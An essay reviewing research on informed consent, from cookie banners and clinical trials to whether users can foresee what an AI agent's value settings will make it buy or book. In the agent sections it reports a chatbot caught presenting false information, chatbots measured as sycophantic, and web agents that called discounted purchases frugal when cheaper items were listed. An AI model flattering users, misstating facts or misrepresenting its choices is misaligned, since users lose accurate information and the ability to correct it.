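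Visitors sometimes wrongly believe they have no alternative to accepting. When Utz and colleagues asked visitors what would happen if they clicked "Decline", 28 of the 94 who answered expected to lose access to the site, and another 12 thought the site would act as if they had accepted. Both groups were wrong about this website, and a sentence on the banner could have corrected the first group. The second group had some reason to be cynical, though. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), a review of research on web tracking, reports that many sites keep collecting data after an explicit refusal.

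Design is the easiest of the three causes to isolate, because an experimenter can move a button and change nothing else. The remedy is to require that accept and reject buttons be equally accessible and that boxes start unticked, and to check that sites obey the user's choice. Better explanations would not be a substitute, since wording had so little effect in the German experiment. *SoK* (2023), a review of work on privacy rules, likewise finds that many wording changes have no significant effect, though it matters whether the buttons present the choice as a gain or a loss.

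It is harder to tell from Marotta-Wurgler's data why some shoppers read a one-sided license and bought the software anyway. They may have had no better alternative, misunderstood the license, or not minded its terms.

### The case for not reading

Some economists and lawyers think it is sensible to skip the terms, for reasons that Bakos and colleagues summarize in an earlier version of their study, from 2009. Most of the events that a contract provides for will probably never happen, and a customer who dislikes a clause cannot change it. Courts also offer some protection. American judges can refuse to enforce a term that is both hard to find or understand and so one-sided that it would "shock the conscience" of an informed buyer. Some also refuse to enforce obscure clauses that a reasonable consumer would not expect.

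No court would enforce the clause requiring users to give NameDrop a kidney, so the people who missed it were in no danger from it. The experiment's more ordinary trap clauses are a better test of the argument. One clause in the privacy policy for the older participants let the company switch on a user's camera or microphone at any time, without further notice. It could harm a user long before a court reviewed it, but only one participant in 500 mentioned it.

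A second protection is supposed to come from other customers. Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde argued in 1979 that if enough buyers read the terms and shop around, sellers will offer everyone decent terms to keep those buyers. In their numerical example, a third of buyers are informed, but only about 0.2% of software shoppers opened the license. Bakos and colleagues estimated that a seller would do better to lose all of these readers than to give every customer one extra favorable term, a promise of maintenance and support. Sellers may still behave well to protect their reputations, but the study did not test this.

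People do seem to save their attention for doubtful cases. Shoppers opened licenses more often when the company was small or the software was free, roughly as one would expect if they were weighing the effort of reading against the risk. The argument works fairly well as a defense of people who don't read. It also fits a modest view of consent, on which people can choose not to learn the details if they know the main risks. The legal scholar Karl Llewellyn called what customers give in such cases "blanket assent" to reasonable terms. But blanket assent is acceptable only if somebody else keeps the terms reasonable.

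### From notices to agents

If users don't read an agent's value settings, nobody else can protect them well. A judge would have no ground for striking out a preset that values an hour at $30, because it isn't outrageous. But it may be wrong for a particular user, or for a particular occasion, such as their mother's birthday. Careful readers would not protect the others either. Schwartz and Wilde assumed that all buyers want the same quality of terms, whereas people choose value settings precisely because they want different things. If only busy lawyers study a "time saver" preset, the company will learn only what suits them.

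Permissions are closer to ordinary contract terms. Almost everyone wants an agent that cannot empty their bank account, so courts, reviewers and a company's concern for its reputation can help rule out agents that could. If the defaults are cautious, a user who skips the list of permissions risks less than one who skips the description of a preset.

Users also have better reasons to read about an agent than about cookies. They have one agent or a few, rather than 1,462 websites, so they can spare ten minutes to read. They probably care more about what an agent writes to their landlord than about where an advertiser stores their browsing history. Even with cookies, people draw distinctions when the difference matters to them. Farronato and colleagues found that participants accepted cookies less often on adult, political and government sites. Of the few who chose among types of cookie, 83%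 allowed those that remember preferences or make the site work, and only 7% allowed advertising cookies.

Users also see some of the results of an agent's choices. McDonald and Cranor borrow a distinction from economics between qualities that buyers can check in advance, such as color, those they discover through use, such as whether a shampoo works, and those they cannot judge even afterwards, such as the nutrients in food. What a website does with data is often of the last kind. An agent's purchases are partly of the second kind, because the user can see that the gift hamper was a mistake when it arrives. But the user does not see the photo book that the agent passed over, and if they liked the hamper, they would have no reason to ask about alternatives. Users can therefore learn from experience to correct a setting that produces bad choices, but not one that keeps producing acceptable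 choices when better ones were available.

None of these experiments tested agents, but the effects of design probably carry over with little change. A setup screen that offers "Allow all" and "Settings" has the same form as the banner that hid the option to refuse. Agents also make it harder to tell whether refusing is a real option. Most websites can show a page without advertising cookies, but an agent cannot arrange a meeting without seeing the calendar. If a company also marks access to the mailbox as "necessary", users can't easily tell whether the task needs it or the company merely wants it. Some of the German visitors suspected that "necessary" cookies were ones the company merely wanted.

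A sceptic about consent needs to show that users lack even minimum knowledge, including the main risks and how to refuse. Cookie users knew more about the risks than their reading habits would suggest. Fewer than 4% of the American participants were unsure what cookies do, and 43% named loss of privacy as a cost of sharing data. But about 52% believed that closing the banner meant rejecting cookies, when most American sites treat it as acceptance. These people did not think they had agreed to anything. Longer explanations of tracking would not have helped them, but a label on the close button would, as would a rule that closing the banner counts as refusal. The same applies to an agent's setup screen, which a user in a hurry is just as likely to close.

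## Tests of what patients and trial participants understand

Website visitors decide about cookies alone, in a few seconds, and most lose little if they choose wrong. Patients deciding whether to join a clinical trial have much more at stake, and a doctor or nurse explains the study and answers their questions. Researchers must also explain the risks, a duty that *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics* traces from the Nuremberg Code through international guidelines to national regulations. According to CISCRP's *From compliance to comprehension* (2025), regulators in the United States and Europe have begun to focus less on whether researchers meet the formal requirements and more on whether participants understand what they are told.

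Trials probably also show medical consent at its best. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska (2021), in *The reality of informed consent*, think that ordinary patients are unlikely to understand more than trial participants and may well understand less, because trial staff explain things more thoroughly. But some trial participants are very ill, and critically ill people understand less. People setting up an AI agent are usually healthy and in no danger, but they have no trained staff to answer their questions.

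### What participants grasp and what they miss

*Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 103 studies that tested 135 groups of participants or their parents. The table shows the average share who understood each point and the range in which the true average probably lies.

| What participants had to understand | Share who did | 95% interval |
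|---|---|---|
| They can withdraw at any time | 75.8% | 70.6–80.3 |
| They are taking part in research | 74.7% | 68.8–79.8 |
| Taking part is voluntary | 74.7% | 67.9–80.5 |
| The possible benefits | 74.0% | 65.0–81.3 |
| The purpose of the study | 69.6% | 63.5–75.1 |
| The risks and side effects | 67.0% | 57.4–75.4 |
| Their information is confidential | 66.2% | 55.3–75.7 |
| They can get other treatment if they withdraw | 64.1% | 53.7–73.4 |
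| The study compares treatments | 62.9% | 45.5–77.5 |
| The treatment may not work | 62.4% | 50.1–73.2 |
| At least one risk, by name | 54.9% | 43.3–65.0 |
| Placebo | 53.3% | 38.4–67.6 |
| Randomization | 52.1% | 41.3–62.7 |

Participants best understood facts about their own position, such as being free to leave. They had the most trouble with randomization, in which chance decides who gets which treatment, and with placebos, which are dummy treatments given for comparison. Both conflict with people's expectation that a doctor will choose a treatment because it suits the patient. Two thirds of participants understood the risks by the studies' own measures, but little more than half could name one.

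The averages combine groups whose understanding differed widely. In the 14 studies that Pietrzykowski and Smilowska reviewed, the share who understood randomization ranged from 10% among rheumatology patients in Argentina to 96% in one group of candidates for an American HIV vaccine trial. In a malaria vaccine trial in Mali, 85% of urban participants but only 21% of rural ones understood that taking part was voluntary.

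Patients sometimes understand randomization better than other parts of a trial. *Knowledge and understanding of information after taking decision to participate or not* tested 80 men with prostate cancer after they had accepted or refused a place in a trial that compared surgery with radiotherapy. More than 80% understood randomization, perhaps because it is easy to picture chance deciding between an operation and radiation. Fewer than half correctly answered questions about the trial's risks or its unproven nature.

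Tam and colleagues found no significant improvement in participants' understanding of any point over 30 years, despite international guidelines and many attempts to explain trials better. They offer four possible reasons: people may have reached the limit of what they can understand, trials may have become more complicated, researchers may not have tried hard enough, or the data may be too limited to show a change. The last three are all plausible, but a fixed limit seems the least likely, since nearly everyone understood randomization in some studies.

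PLOS ONE has retracted *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) in a notice titled *Retraction* (2025), so the older figures remain the better guide. Its figures are still in circulation, including one that only 4.8% of participants understood placebos.

### Feeling informed

People are poor judges of their own understanding. Bertoli and colleagues asked 105 participants in rheumatology trials in Argentina to rate their knowledge of their study, and also tested them. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska report that 51.4% rated their knowledge as high, but only 14.3% scored high. Even if everyone who scored high also rated their knowledge as high, 72% of the participants who gave themselves a high rating had overrated themselves.

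Only 10% of these patients understood randomization, which is hard to explain by a difference in what patients and researchers meant by "high". The two groups may still have meant different things, since a patient who knows enough for their own purposes could reasonably call that high.

Most of them (83.5%) said they had read the whole consent form. Either reading it was not enough for them to understand it, or they exaggerated, as people in the NameDrop study seem to have done about Facebook's privacy policy. Physicians' overconfidence in their own explanations is also among the main obstacles to understanding, according to Pietrzykowski and Smilowska. A company that wants to know whether users understand their agent's settings has to quiz them, because asking "Is this clear?" will mostly measure confidence.

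### Knowing it is a trial, and expecting treatment

Some people know they are in a trial but still think of it as care designed for them. Researchers call this the therapeutic misconception. In ordinary care, a doctor chooses the drug and adjusts the dose to suit the patient, whereas a trial follows a fixed plan meant to produce knowledge that will help future patients. People with the misconception may have heard about the plan, but they assume somebody arranged it for their benefit.

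In *Assessment of the understanding of informed consent including participants' experiences*, all 15 participants in a trial on gestational diabetes, which develops during pregnancy, knew that they had joined a trial and agreed that trials are mainly meant to improve the treatment of future patients. Yet 13 wrongly thought that every treatment in their own trial was standard for their condition, and the other two were unsure. In an American study of 50 cancer patients that Pietrzykowski and Smilowska describe, everyone knew that they were taking part in research, but only 20% understood that the benefits were uncertain and that taking part carried extra risks.

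Warnings may not be enough to correct the mistake. Tam and colleagues found it more often in phase I trials, which test a drug's safety and dose on a small number of people, even though participants in those trials were more likely than participants in other trials to understand the risks and their freedom to withdraw.

Users of an agent could easily make a similar mistake. A traveler may know that a travel company runs the booking agent and still assume that the agent has searched every airline. A notice that the company "works with partners" would help about as little as the word "trial" helped the women with diabetes. To correct the mistake, the notice would have to explain how the partnerships affect which flights the agent considers.

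### What raises comprehension

Nishimura, Carey and colleagues (2013), in *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process*, reviewed randomized trials of 54 attempts to explain research better. Because the trials used different tests, the review converts their results to a common scale:

effect = (average score with the new method − average score with the old one) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

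An effect of 0.5 means the average score rose by half a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores differ.

| Method | Attempts | Attempts with a significant gain | Combined effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video or computer presentation | 16 | 5 | 0.30 (not significant) |
| Improved consent form | 22 | 9 | 1.73 |
| Longer discussion | 6 | 3 | 0.53 or 1.03 |
| Quiz with feedback | 3 | 1 | not calculated |
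| Other | 7 | 2 | not calculated |

The review gives two figures for the gain from longer discussions, 0.53 in its summary and 1.03 in its detailed results, but both are significant.

The effect of 1.73 for improved forms is implausibly large. It would mean that the average reader of an improved form does better than about 96% of people who read the ordinary one, and most of the raw scores don't show a difference that large. The large effects come mainly from simulations, in which volunteers read about a trial that they are not going to join. The combined effect was 2.23 in simulations and 0.57 in real trials, where it was not statistically significant. For example, a simpler booklet raised the scores of 146 healthy volunteers from 64% to 85%, but a simpler form for 207 cancer patients facing a real decision raised theirs only from 69% to 72%. The same doubt applies to a 2026 experiment with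 shorter forms, *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, which used healthy adults and left out the conversation with staff.

Conversation has better support from real trials, although only a few have tested it. In a trial with 230 participants, cancer patients who got a phone call from an oncology nurse after the usual explanation scored 83%, compared with 66% for those who got no call. In another, with 57 cancer patients, doctors who followed a procedure for complete disclosure raised scores from 62% to 74%. It was also the only trial in the review in which a better explanation seems to have reduced participation. If fuller explanations discourage some people, a company offering AI agents has a commercial reason to keep its explanations short.

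Quizzes can also help people learn. In a trial with 100 elderly volunteers, those who had to repeat a quiz after wrong answers, up to three times, scored 89%, compared with 69% for the others. Part of that gain may come from practice at the quiz.

The format of an explanation matters particularly when it describes risks. In a large online simulation, parents who saw risks and benefits as pictographs, which show numbers as rows of small figures, scored 67%, compared with 49% for those who read the same information as text. Tables did not help. But Coyle and Gillies, in *A systematic review of risk communication in clinical trials*, found little research on how to present probabilities to people deciding whether to join a trial.

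### Explanations from an AI

A language model can answer a patient's questions at any hour and without a time limit. *Enhancing Patients’ Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies of AI in medical consent. Experts judged a model's answers or documents in most of the studies, and the AI took part in obtaining consent in only five.

The most relevant trial is a Turkish one by Aydin and colleagues on coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. Patients who could ask GPT-3 questions understood the risks significantly better than those who got the usual explanation from a physician. They were no more satisfied, however, so a satisfaction survey would not have shown the improvement.

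Two other trials are less informative about patients' understanding than they may seem. In Canada, Chung and colleagues had men talk to ChatGPT before an appointment about a vasectomy. Providers rated these men's understanding at 8.8, compared with 6.7 for the other patients, but nobody tested it. Their appointments were also about three minutes shorter. In China, Gan and colleagues found that patients who used ChatGPT before a knee replacement were less anxious and more satisfied with the preparation, but neither result shows that they understood the operation better.

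Dababneh and colleagues have some concerns about bias in the trials, mainly because patients and staff knew who was using the AI. They also describe a study in which 94% of patients found GPT-4's answers easy to understand, although a standard readability formula based on syllable counts and sentence lengths rated the text as very difficult. The study didn't test comprehension, so it is unclear whether the formula underestimated what patients could follow or the patients were as overconfident as Bertoli's.

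All of these trials used models that are now several generations old, so their factual errors are a poor guide to those of current models. *Digitalizing informed consent in healthcare* (Goldschmitt, Gleim and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 27 studies of digital consent in routine care up to June 2024. It concluded that digital tools can improve understanding, but that AI did not yet seem suitable for use without medical oversight. Its conclusion about AI is also a poor guide to current models.

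### How good the tests are

Researchers do not agree on what counts as understanding. In *Measuring and evaluating participant understanding of consent processes in clinical trials*, Faisal, Wade and colleagues (2026) examined 148 studies and found that "understanding" could mean remembering facts, reasoning about them or appreciating how they apply to oneself. A participant might pass a test of recall by correctly repeating that half the group will get a placebo, yet fail a test of appreciation because they feel sure the doctor will make sure they get the real drug.

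Most questionnaires test recall. Of the 14 studies that Pietrzykowski and Smilowska reviewed, only one let participants consult the consent form while they answered. In that study, success depended heavily on finding the right passage. On one question about benefits, 97% of those who found it answered correctly, compared with about 35% of the rest. Most tests therefore don't measure the ability to look something up, which is a useful kind of knowledge.

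Guessing pushes the scores the other way. Suppose a question has two possible answers, a share *k* of the participants know the right one, and the rest guess. The share who answer correctly is then

*k* + (1 − *k*) ÷ 2.

With this correction, a result of 75.8% would mean that only 51.6% knew the answer. The correction is too large for most of the studies, because many used interviews or let people answer "unsure". But when participants had to answer in their own words, they did worse on several points, including the purpose of the study and the freedom to withdraw.

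The timing of the test also affects the results. Some studies tested people within an hour of the explanation and others up to five years later. In Tam and colleagues' analysis, fewer participants could name a risk when they were tested later. Faisal and colleagues point out that a late test may measure what people remember and reveal little about what they understood when they agreed. Someone who understood an operation, consented to it and then forgot the details still gave informed consent.

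A late test is less unfair for an agent's settings than for an operation. A patient consents to an operation once, but a value setting keeps affecting purchases for months, and the user is supposed to be able to change it at any time. A user who has forgotten that "time saver" is on can't decide to turn it off. So what they remember two months later, when the agent orders their mother's present, matters as well as what they understood during setup.

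Tests are most useful before the person agrees, when researchers can still correct misunderstandings. Twelve of the studies that Faisal and colleagues reviewed tested people at that point. However, only three tools had strong evidence that they measure understanding accurately and consistently. One of them takes 56 minutes because a researcher has to go through a recording of the whole conversation. The most widely used questionnaire takes about seven minutes, but the evidence for it is weak.

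### Which part of a trial is most like a value setting?

Permissions resemble the points that trial participants understand best. "The agent can read my calendar" and "I can take this back" are already settled when the user agrees, like the freedom to leave a trial. Value settings are closer to randomization and risk, because they concern outcomes that nobody knows yet. A user who taps "time saver" lets a procedure choose their mother's present, much as a participant in a randomized trial lets a procedure choose their treatment. Both need to understand how the procedure works before they can see its result.

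Value settings are in one respect harder to explain than randomization, because their effects are harder to quantify. Researchers can tell participants that they have, for example, a one-in-two chance of getting the new drug, and can often report how many earlier patients had a given side effect. To estimate how often an agent set to "time saver" picks a hamper over a photo book, a company would have to try the preset on many errands, and the answer would still depend on what the shops offered.

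Value settings are easier to understand in another respect, since everyone has traded time against money and few people have taken part in a randomized experiment. But that familiarity may mislead users. Patients who don't follow an explanation of randomization may at least notice that the idea is strange to them. "My time matters more than my money" seems to need no explanation, so users are likely to feel they understand it whether or not they do.

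These results partly support scepticism about consent. Many trial participants lacked even the minimum knowledge that valid consent requires. In the pooled figures, about a quarter did not know they were in research, a third did not understand the risks, and more than a third did not know they could get other treatment if they left. They had professionals to explain these things, so it would be surprising if people understood more from an AI agent's setup screen.

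The sceptic must also show that no practical design would help, and the nurse's telephone call is evidence against this. Hospitals can't easily afford an extra call to every patient, but an agent could hold a similar conversation with every user at very little cost, provided it could tell them accurately what a setting will make it do.

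## Experiments on whether users can foresee what a value setting does

An agent would have less to explain if users could tell from a setting's wording what it would do. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) tested something close to this in *Neural Transparency*. They had 80 Americans write instructions for a chatbot that would offer emotional support. Before chatting with it, participants predicted its character on eight scales from 0 to 10. Each scale ran between two opposite traits, such as honest and sycophantic (inclined to flatter and agree), for a total of 16 traits. The researchers dropped toxicity because none of the chatbots scored above zero on it.

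Participants misjudged 11 of the other 15 traits. They expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging, honest and funny than the scores indicated, and less sycophantic, formal and serious. But they foresaw which way their instructions would push the chatbot. On every trait, people who predicted more of it tended to get more of it, with a correlation of 0.68 for empathy.

How much the errors matter depends on the scores, which do not come from the conversations. For each trait, the researchers had a language model write pairs of opposite instructions, for example to respond with compassion or with detachment. Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, then answered the same questions under both. While a model processes text it computes long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers averaged these for the compassionate answers and for the detached ones, and subtracted one average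 from the other. The result, *b*, is a direction inside the model that goes with empathy. To score a participant's instructions, they took the activations at the end of the text, *a*, and measured how far these lay along that direction:

score = (*a* · *b*) ÷ ‖*b*‖

Finally, they rescaled the scores so that 1 was the highest that any of a set of deliberately extreme instructions had reached.

The researchers checked this method on instructions that a model had written to express each trait at five levels of strength. The intended level explained 73% to 90% of the variation in scores for empathy, sociability, formality, humor and toxicity, but only 56% for sycophancy and 34% for making things up. The findings about honesty and truthfulness are therefore less reliable than the one about empathy. Participants who predicted 9 out of 10 for empathy also did not know that 10 stood for the most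 empathetic instructions a model could write, and a score of zero may not mean neutral. Some of the 11 errors may therefore come from participants interpreting the scale differently. This problem does not affect the correlations, so the evidence that people foresee the direction is stronger than the evidence that they misjudge the amount.

About half of the participants saw a chart of their chatbot's predicted traits before they talked to it. They rated the chart's helpfulness at 6.0 out of 7, and after the conversation they trusted their chatbots more than the other group did (5.6 against 5.1). But they revised their instructions no more often than the other group, and their chatbots ended up similar to that group's. The evidence that the chart increased trust is also weak, because the change in trust from before the conversation to after it did not differ significantly between the groups.

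The chart also made no difference to how confident participants were that they could predict unintended behavior. But Karny and colleagues did not ask participants to predict the traits a second time, so the chart may have improved their foresight without the study measuring it. It did help one participant, who had asked for truth and honesty, saw on the chart that the chatbot gave both little priority, and then caught the chatbot presenting false information. Still, a company that judged such a chart by its effect on trust would keep it whether or not users learned anything from it.

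### What agents do with a value word

Unlike a chatbot's character, which shows in its writing, an agent's values show in what it buys and books. In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026) gave four web agents 14 errands on copies of sites such as Amazon, Yelp and Google Flights. The agents acted for Sarah, an invented 30-year-old who had a broad value, such as frugality or tradition, in some runs, a more concrete preference, such as vegan products or cost savings, in others, and neither in the rest. The agents completed 427 runs and wrote out their reasoning as they went.

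| Sarah's value or preference | Errand | What an agent took it to mean |
|---|---|---|
| Tradition | Coffee shop | Family-owned or long-established; in another run, highly rated |
| Innovation | Milk | Turmeric milk powder or added nutrients; in another run, organic |
| Convenience | Milk | The first product on the page |
| Frugality | Headphones | The first pair with a discount badge |
| Vegan | Coffee shop | A café with the word "vegetarian" in a review |
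| Self-service | Several | Anything done online |

Most of these readings are defensible, which makes it difficult for users to predict which one an agent will follow. A user who typed "tradition" could hardly know whether it would lead to an old family café or to one with four and a half stars. The agents failed more clearly on frugality. They consistently bought the discounted headphones and called the choice frugal, even when the page listed cheaper comparable pairs without a discount badge.

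Badges like this one also shortened the agents' searches. When given a value, the GPT-4o agent took 5.9 steps on errands without badges and 2.6 on errands with them. Only six of the errands had badges, so other differences between the errands could explain part of the gap, but the gap remained when the researchers controlled for the type of task. Runs that ended in a choice consistent with Sarah's value took about 1.8 more steps than runs that ended in a contrary choice.

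Agents interpreted concrete preferences more literally than broad values. An agent told to save costs searched for "discount headphones" and set a price filter, while an agent given a broad value would compare several items and reason about what the value required. The effects of a concrete preference should therefore be easier to foresee, but only if the site has a matching filter. How concrete a preference is thus depends on the site as well as the wording. Without a filter for local businesses, an agent told to support them guessed that a milk brand called Hoosier Hill Farm "might be a local choice".

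The experiment had no users, so whether they would find preferences more predictable than values is still a guess. The researchers measured how similar the agents' routes were by counting the pairs of consecutive actions that two runs shared. On a scale where 1 means the same pattern, runs with the same value or preference averaged 0.17 and runs with different ones averaged 0.08. The instruction clearly had an effect, but the measure pools values with preferences, and it compares clicks, while users need to foresee the purchase.

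Agents given no value to follow still tended to buy cheaper products. On average, they bought headphones from the cheapest tenth of the range and milk from the cheapest third. A user who leaves the setting blank therefore still ends up with a value, which no screen displays.

All four agents ran on models that newer ones have since surpassed, and a current agent may not be influenced by a discount badge. But "tradition" is still ambiguous, so even a better model has to choose a meaning unless it asks the user to clarify.

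### Values inferred from conversation

An agent could also infer a user's values from what they say, without a written setting. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people, nearly all in their early twenties, chat for about a month with an AI companion called Day. Day had instructions to be a curious friend, with no mention of values. A model then used each person's messages to predict their answers to a standard 57-question survey about values.

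Its answers agreed moderately with people's own answers, with a correlation of about 0.58. On the survey's six-point scale, 30.1% of the ratings matched exactly and 63.6% came within one point. The second figure is less impressive because two people who picked points at random would land within one point of each other 44% of the time (16 of the 36 possible pairs), and more often if both favored the same end of the scale.

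However, the participants' own answers were an imperfect standard. When they compared two unlabeled charts, one drawn from their survey and one from the model's guesses, 5 of the 20 chose the model's as the better description of them. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (Yun, Taranova and colleagues, 2026) discusses the same 20 people and gives some of the reasons. One participant had misread survey questions that the model interpreted correctly. Another blamed a Korean habit of choosing the middle of the scale.

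The model's typical mistake was to assume that people didn't care about things they hadn't mentioned. One man rated living in a secure and stable country at 5 out of 6, but the model gave it 2 because the subject had never come up. After reading the model's explanation, he began to agree with it: "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." He may have learned something about himself, or he may have abandoned a sincere answer because the explanation was fluent, and neither he nor the researchers could easily tell which. An agent choosing a birthday present for a user's mother could make the same mistake, because people tell an assistant that helps with their work a lot about that work and perhaps very little about their mothers.

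What people say can also mislead. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Words or Deeds?*, had people play a six-round game in which they could talk with an agent before deciding whether to cooperate with it. Eight language models tried to predict the decisions. When players had said what they would do, access to the conversation barely improved the models' accuracy, because the gains when players kept their word were mostly offset by losses when they broke it.

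### Whether there is a settled value to record

Many psychologists think people often form a preference while answering a question, so that the answer depends partly on the question. This view challenges the assumption behind both typed and inferred settings that the user already has a value for the agent to learn. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, recalls a classic experiment in which Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. None mentioned the pair's position, and they explained their choice by differences that did not exist.

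The weight an agent stores for its user's time could be just as accidental. It may depend on whether the designer asked about saving an hour at an airport or giving up an hour with family photographs.

Experiments on choice blindness suggest that people may not recognize their own choices. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces was more attractive, then asked them to explain their choice. Sometimes the researchers used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had not chosen. Most people explained a choice they had not made. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes a repeat of the experiment on computers in Singapore, and Wu tried the method on 50 people choosing the better of two AI answers.

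People can also fail to notice that their stated opinions have been changed. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 moral statements, then used a hidden slip of paper to reverse the meaning of two of them. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) altered 4,848 online answers to political questions before an Argentine election.

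| Experiment | What the experimenters switched | Switches people noticed at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wu | The better of two AI answers | 9% |
| Johansson, Hall and colleagues | The more attractive face | 13% |
| *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* | The more attractive face | 17% |
| Hall and colleagues | Agreement with a moral statement | 41% |
| Rieznik and colleagues | An answer on a political issue | 45% |

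People noticed more when they had a stake in the answer, but they still did not notice reliably. In the moral survey, 69% of participants accepted at least one of the two reversals, and nearly a third of the reversals went unnoticed even when the person had chosen an endpoint of the scale. Half of the participants rated abstract principles and corrected 44% of the reversals. The other half rated concrete issues, such as government surveillance of e-mail, and corrected 50%, which is not a significant difference. So replacing an abstract value like "frugality" with a concrete instruction like "the cheapest pair" may make an agent easier to predict without making its user any surer of wanting it.

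Other results suggest that people do have values. Rieznik and colleagues told people that their answers, some of them altered, put them closer to the candidate they opposed. Only 5% then changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of people whose answers were unaltered. The difference was not significant, though an earlier Swedish experiment had found a shift. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) changed people's ratings of how likable some faces were. Participants missed about 41% of the changes, but when asked later to recall their original ratings, they gave the altered ones only 3% of the time. In Singapore, the switches changed which faces people preferred for some minutes, but not for days.

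These results fit the narrower conclusion that people are poor at checking a record of what they chose. This is a problem for a common design in which an agent lists what it has learned about its user ("You prefer to save time") and asks for confirmation. If an entry is wrong, many users will probably confirm it anyway, and some will give reasons for it.

### Recognizing a bad outcome

A good reply to this is that users may not have to foresee what a value setting does, as long as they can see what it did and correct it. Most people can tell when they haven't got the haircut they wanted, even though few can describe it beforehand.

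Yun and colleagues had a model answer questions, such as what the rich owe to society, in each participant's name. It produced four versions, based on the person's conversations, their survey answers, random values and the opposite of their views. Without knowing which was which, participants rated each version from 0 (not like me at all) to 100 (very much like me). The conversation version averaged 77 and the opposite version 35, which is some evidence that people can recognize their own views. But an opposite is easy to reject. A smaller difference, such as an agent valuing its user's time at $50 an hour instead of $30, would probably be harder to notice because the agent would still sound like the user.

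Choice blindness, the failure to notice that one's choice has been switched, may partly be a failure to report what one noticed. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, switched people's choices between photographs while measuring their pupils, which widen with surprise. Participants objected to 56% of the switches at the time. Afterwards, when shown every pair of photographs, they identified 84% of the switched ones and wrongly picked out few others. Their pupils had also widened at switches they had not objected to. With faces, which are harder to remember, the share identified afterwards was only 43%. The researchers estimate that people had noticed about two thirds of the switches they did not report. They acknowledge that participants may have worked out some of these afterwards, but the results for photographs are too accurate to be guesswork.

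Some participants noticed the wrong pictures but kept quiet because they thought they had pressed the wrong key. Of the ten who never objected, nine had assumed that the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Users of an agent could easily make similar assumptions, thinking that they set it up wrong or that this is just how it works. If the agent then treats their silence as approval, it will become more confident in a value that they dislike.

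Asking people directly seems to help them notice switches. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that adolescents noticed only about 10% of switches at the time but identified more than half when questioned afterwards. Each month, an agent could show its user the past month's purchases, each beside the runner-up, and ask which ones they would have decided differently. The user needs to see the runner-up, since Grassi's participants did well with both photographs in view.

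Correction comes too late for the first case, and no question can change that. This hardly matters for headphones that the user can return, but it matters a good deal for a blunt letter to the landlord, so the user still needs some foresight for actions like that.

### A test of foresight

Valid consent requires people to know the main risks and their rough size. A reasonable standard of foresight is therefore that users can usually tell how a setting will shift the agent's choices in cases they have not seen before, and that it seldom gives them a bad surprise about anything important. Knowing only the preset's name is not enough, but expecting users to predict every purchase would be too strict, since people cannot do that even for a spouse.

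A company could test for this by running the agent under the user's setting on, say, 20 errands with two options each. The user would see the options, predict the agent's choice, and then say which option they would want and how much they would mind getting the other. The copied websites that Gebreegziabher and colleagues built would supply some good errands. Most people would presumably expect a frugal agent to buy the cheapest headphones.

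As with the medical quizzes, the score needs a correction for guessing. If the agent picks the cheaper option in 14 of the 20 errands, someone who answers "the cheaper one" every time scores 70% and has understood nothing. A fairer measure is

foresight = (*p* − *g*) ÷ (*c* − *g*),

where *p* is the share the user gets right, *g* is the share that the best single guess would get right, and *c* is the highest share that anyone could expect to get right. An agent that always makes the same choice in the same case has a *c* of 1. A user who gets 17 of 20 right then scores (0.85 − 0.70) ÷ (1 − 0.70) = 0.5. If the agent is less consistent and makes its usual choice only nine times in ten, *c* is 0.9 and the same user scores 0.75, because part of the error was the agent's.

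Some users will predict the agent's choices well just by assuming that it shares their tastes. To detect this, the test could repeat a few errands under a different setting. Users who understand what the setting does will change their predictions where the agent changes its choice.

Not every wrong prediction is a problem for consent.

| | The user wants what the agent chose | The user wants the other option |
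|---|---|---|
| The user predicted it | Nothing to fix | The user can accept the trade-off or change the setting |
| The user did not predict it | A lucky miss | An unwelcome surprise |

Only the unwelcome surprises show that the user agreed to something they would have refused if they had foreseen it. The user who chose $30 an hour with flights in mind, and would have expected the photo book for their mother, has found an unwelcome surprise. The acceptable number of these surprises depends on the stakes. Two in twenty may be tolerable when the agent buys presents under $120, but one would be too many if it settles insurance claims.

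If people form their preferences as they answer, the test will influence the wishes it records. Shuffling the errands would keep their order from consistently favoring one answer. The company could also repeat some of the errands two weeks later. If a user reverses their own wish in 4 of 20 cases, they have no settled preference in those 4 for a setting to match, and the agent should ask in such cases instead of relying on a weight.

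Outsiders should choose the errands, because companies would be tempted to pick easy ones. People who spend 51 seconds on terms of service will not answer 20 questions to set up an assistant, but a few hundred volunteers could show whether people who pick "time saver" generally foresee what it does. Drug companies similarly test a leaflet on some readers before printing it for everyone. Users could take a shorter version, with three or four errands, when they are about to give the agent power over something expensive. After updating the model, the provider can rerun the old errands without involving users, then ask them only about those in which the agent now chooses differently.

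## Layered consent: tests of summaries, presets and defaults

Few users will complete even a short test of a preset, so most of what they learn about it has to fit on the screen where they choose it. Layered consent works within this limit by putting a short summary first, then more detail, then the full text. It relies on the summary covering what most people need and on everyone else reading further.

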